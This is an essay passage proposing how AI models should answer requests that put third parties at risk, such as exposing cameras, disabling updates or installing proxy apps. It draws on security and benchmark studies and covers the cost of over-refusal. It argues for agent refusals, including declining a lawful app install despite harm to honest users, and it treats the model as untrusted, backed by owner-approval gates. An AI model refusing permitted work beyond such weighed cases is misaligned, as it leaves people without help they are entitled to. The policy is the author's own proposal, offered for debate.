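*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems (2026)* treats the model inside an agent as completely untrusted, on the grounds that models are unlikely to become resistant to manipulation soon. Security then has to hold even if an attacker controls what the model writes. For home devices, this means the software around the model should ask the owner before anything opens the home network to outsiders or switches off a protection, rather than rely on the model's judgment alone.

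Such checks have to be selective. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents had to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memories or rules. The requirement cut the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5%, but it also blocked about 94% of the legitimate changes. Asking users to confirm only a few dangerous settings would be much less of a nuisance.

### One answer for millions of users

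A friend who recommends keeping the factory password affects one camera, but an assistant may give much the same advice to everyone who asks, so its developer is choosing a policy. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,727 security questions among about 1.7 million real prompts, or just under 1%. A popular assistant receives so many prompts that even 1% of them is a very large number of questions.

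Large numbers alone don't change what an assistant should do. If a warning burdens one user more than it benefits strangers, giving it to a million users multiplies both the burden and the benefit by a million, so the burden is still greater. Scale matters because the combined harm from many devices can differ from the harm of one device multiplied by their number.

Mirai illustrates Budolfson's point about slack. Its operators had so many spare devices that securing one more camera would probably not have stopped the 2016 attack on Krebs on Security. But if better advice had protected half of their devices, they might have served fewer customers or had to find more devices. A policy can make a large difference even when a single answer makes none, so a developer can't excuse a careless policy by showing that each answer is harmless.

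When an assistant gives everyone the same answer, any mistake in it also reaches everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a related problem in hiring. It models firms that choose from the same pool of applicants, either judging them independently or all using one algorithm. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any single firm's judgment, the firms together can end up with worse hires when they all use it. If the first firm overlooks a good applicant, a second firm using the same algorithm will too, while one judging independently might not.

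The result doesn't carry over directly, because camera owners aren't competing for the same applicants, but the risk of shared mistakes does. Suppose twenty advisers each serve 50,000 camera owners, and each adviser has an independent 5% chance of giving bad advice. On average, 50,000 owners will get bad advice, and the chance that all million will is practically zero. If one assistant with the same 5% chance serves everyone, the average is still 50,000, but there is a 5% chance that criminals get a million cameras with the same weakness.

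Good advice spreads in the same way. If an assistant always sets a new password before making a camera reachable from the internet, it protects people who would never have read a security tip. One correction by the developer can also improve the next million answers, which is much faster than correcting a million people who each advise their friends.

Assistants don't always answer the same question the same way. Kim and colleagues asked five models 270 questions, ten times each. Claude 4.7 gave contradictory accounts of what HTTPS, the standard protection for web traffic, guarantees. Llama 4 was the most consistent but gave the worst answers on average, so a developer should make sure an answer is right before making it consistent.

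Tests that measure only effects on the user could miss a bad policy. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) evaluated ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations. Their 809 measures concern the individual user's wellbeing, including relationships with other people. An assistant that treated users kindly could probably do well on such a test even if it helped them expose their cameras.

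### Four ways to answer

An assistant can help silently, help and mention the risk to others once, offer a safer way to the same goal, or decline.

An assistant has some good reasons to stay silent about the risk. Most people who ask for help with a setting have already decided what they want, and people who get pointless warnings learn to skip the useful ones. Models can also be bad at judging when there is cause for concern. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. The average score was 82%, but 14% of the answers scored below 65%. One model recommended that a user who suspected malware get rid of the device. Another suggested that someone who wanted more privacy in their payment apps open an account at a different bank. A sensible user who gets an answer like that might ignore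 the assistant's next warning.

An assistant's silence about a risk is much harder to defend when somebody else bears it. In *HelpBench*, one model suggested a way around a platform's ban and noted that it might break the rules, "but that's between you and the app". That answer at least involves both parties to the dispute. When a hijacked camera attacks a website, the site's owner isn't part of the conversation and can't object.

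Mentioning the risk once gives users a fact they may not know and leaves the decision to them. Suppose a million people ask for help with a camera. At Herley's rate for users' time, a warning that takes five seconds to read costs about 2 cents per person, or $20,000 in total. If one person in ten then spends two minutes changing the password, that costs another $48,000. If each exposed camera causes only $1 of harm to strangers, a very low guess, those changes prevent $100,000 of harm, so the warning is worthwhile even though nine people in ten ignore it. Giving the same warning to a million owners of offline computers would also cost $20,000 but wouldn't prevent any harm to strangers.

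The assistant should also mention any risk to the owner, without exaggerating it, because few of the Dutch customers who cleaned up infected devices did it for other people's sake. Repeating the warning after the user has decided burdens them further without adding information.

Offering a safer way to the same goal resembles what doctors call harm reduction. Krieger defends prescribing pharmaceutical heroin to people with severe addictions for whom other treatments have failed. The patients still use a dangerous drug but avoid the greater dangers of an illegal supply. An assistant that helps a user set up remote viewing for a camera, with a strong password, also accepts the user's goal and removes much of the danger. The camera is an easier case than heroin because the owner gives up nothing of value and the remaining risk is much smaller.

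This approach works only if the assistant can offer a safer way to reach the same goal that isn't too burdensome for this user to consider. Replacing an old laptop would be safer than running it without updates, but suggesting a $600 purchase to someone annoyed by reminders is the kind of burdensome advice that *HelpBench* marks down.

Declining is the only one of the four responses in which the assistant takes no part in the harm. That matters most if serious harm is likely and the user has rejected a safer option that has almost no drawbacks. A refusal may also convince some users that the danger is real when a polite warning might not.

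But refused users can go elsewhere, where they may get worse advice. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT 5.5 gave good answers to 98% of prompts and Llama 4 to 47%. A user refused help with the laptop may also not come back to ask whether a suspicious email is a scam. Refusals about ordinary settings could therefore make people less secure overall.

Suppose 100 people ask for help with the camera. If the assistant offers to set a new password, 70 accept and 30 expose the camera with the old one. Refusing everyone does better only if fewer than 30 of the 100 find insecure instructions elsewhere. These figures are invented, but every router manual has instructions, so I would be surprised if refusing everyone worked better. The assistant should offer all 100 the new password and decline only to carry out the insecure version for the 30 who reject it, since some of them won't bother to do it themselves,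 though others will.

### What should decide

The policy below is a proposal, not a description of any developer's rules. The assistant should first consider how likely and how serious the harm to others is. If there is no definite risk to others, it should treat the request as the user's own business. It may still mention a danger to the user, as a helpful friend would, but it has no reason to bring up risks to strangers.

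If others are at risk, the assistant's response should depend mostly on how much a safer option would burden the user. When the burden is small, the assistant should include the safer option in its answer without lecturing. As the burden grows, it should rely more on a brief warning and the user's decision, unless the likely harm is serious enough to justify the burden.

The user's knowledge determines what the assistant needs to explain. A network engineer who installs updates by hand needs no explanation of botnets. But a user who says "I understand" doesn't remove the risk that an insecure camera poses to other people.

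Reversibility is easy to misjudge because the owner can turn updates back on in a moment but can't undo damage already done, such as a day a website spent offline. People also forget to turn updates back on, so a pause that ends automatically is safer than a change that lasts until the owner reverses it.

An assistant should be more careful when it acts as an agent than when it only chats. As an agent, it should confirm risky changes with the user before making them, and should sometimes decline to make a change that it would be willing to discuss. Chat can still cause harm, because a user who follows tailored steps can expose a camera just as effectively as an agent can.

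Adding these considerations into a single score would be a mistake. Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose scoring agents on five dimensions, with harm avoidance making up 25% of the total. They sensibly include whether an agent recognizes irreversible actions and suggest tests in which one step later harms a third party, but they have not yet applied the framework to real agents. In a weighted total, good record-keeping can partly make up for poor harm avoidance, even though records of how an agent exposed the camera do little to help a website's owner.

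### The five requests

| Request | In a chat | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn off laptop updates** | Suggest better timing, mention the risk once, then help | Prefer a temporary pause, but turn updates off if the owner confirms |
| **Expose a camera with its factory password** | Give steps that begin with a new password | Change the password first, and decline to expose the camera without that |
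| **Set up an unofficial streaming box** | Explain the risk of hidden malware and suggest another device | Decline to connect a model known to be infected |
| **Install a bandwidth-sharing app** | Explain whose traffic it carries, then leave the choice to the user | Decline unless there is good evidence that the company checks its customers |
| **Remove antivirus from an offline computer** | Help, without a warning about strangers | Help |

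The camera is the clearest case for changing what the user asked for, because infection is very likely and setting a new password takes almost no effort. The assistant can make the new password the first step in its instructions and explain why in half a sentence. It shouldn't generate the password, because models sometimes produce weak ones, and many users might receive similar passwords that criminals could then guess.

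If the owner insists on keeping the factory password, the assistant should ask why. Several relatives may already know it, and the owner can send them the new one. If the camera is too old to allow a password change, a private connection into the home network may let the owner watch the dog without making the camera reachable by everyone. If that isn't possible either, the assistant should decline to write the steps for exposing the camera, though it can still explain how remote access works.

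The assistant should defer more to the user about the laptop, because it is less likely to hurt someone and updates can be a real burden. A user who complains about interruptions may be happy with overnight installation. If an update breaks a program the user needs, the assistant could suggest delaying that update and keeping the others.

The assistant should tell a user who still wants all updates off, in one sentence, that criminals could use known flaws to steal bank logins or attack other people through the laptop. It should then help, even when acting as an agent. The EU requires an easy way to turn off automatic updates, which gives some support to this approach. If the laptop belongs to an employer, though, the employer should decide. If the manufacturer has already stopped issuing updates, explaining that the laptop is no longer getting any protection would be more useful.

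The main problem with the streaming box is that the user doesn't know whether it contains malware. The assistant can't tell either, unless investigators have identified that model as infected. It should explain that such boxes sometimes arrive with malware that relays criminals' traffic, and suggest a device from a well-known manufacturer. That costs more, but the user may decide it's worth the money after learning that malware on the box could spread to the family's other devices.

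Some users will already own the box. Putting it on a separate guest network can help protect the rest of the household but not strangers, because the box still has an internet connection. An assistant that recommends a guest network should explain this. If that model of box is known to be infected, the best advice is to unplug it, and an agent shouldn't connect it. Not being on any list of known infected models is weak evidence that a box is safe, so the assistant should still give the warning and can then help with lawful uses.

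Removing antivirus software from an offline computer and installing a bandwidth-sharing app both look like private choices, because the user owns the device and knowingly accepts the change. Removing the antivirus program sounds reckless and earning a few dollars from an idle connection sounds harmless, so an assistant that went by how dangerous the requests sound would probably warn the user with the offline computer instead of the one sharing bandwidth, who needs the warning more.

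The app may not harm the user's phone, but the user can't consent on behalf of anyone the company's customers defraud. The user also has no safeguard comparable to changing the camera's password, because only the company can check its customers.

This is a reason to warn the user, but it doesn't justify refusing to discuss the app. Many customers of proxy services have honest purposes, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of the traffic is criminal. A chat assistant should explain that strangers will use the connection under the household's internet address, possibly for crime, and should look for evidence of how the company checks its customers. If the user still wants the app, the assistant can explain how to install it.

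An agent should apply a higher standard because it would be opening the connection to strangers itself. Without good evidence of customer checks, it should decline and leave the installation to the user. This will sometimes deprive an honest user of a small income without protecting anyone. I think this is acceptable, since installing an app by hand takes a minute and the people at risk have no say. Someone who gives more weight to the many honest customers could reasonably let the agent install the app after a warning.

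For the offline computer, the assistant should take the user's word and explain how to remove the program. It could mention USB drives if the user plans to move files to another machine, but botnets are otherwise irrelevant. However, an agent that relies on a model in a data center can't work on a computer that never goes online. If a user asks such an agent to remove the antivirus program from the computer it is running on, that computer is connected, and the agent should point that out before removing anything.
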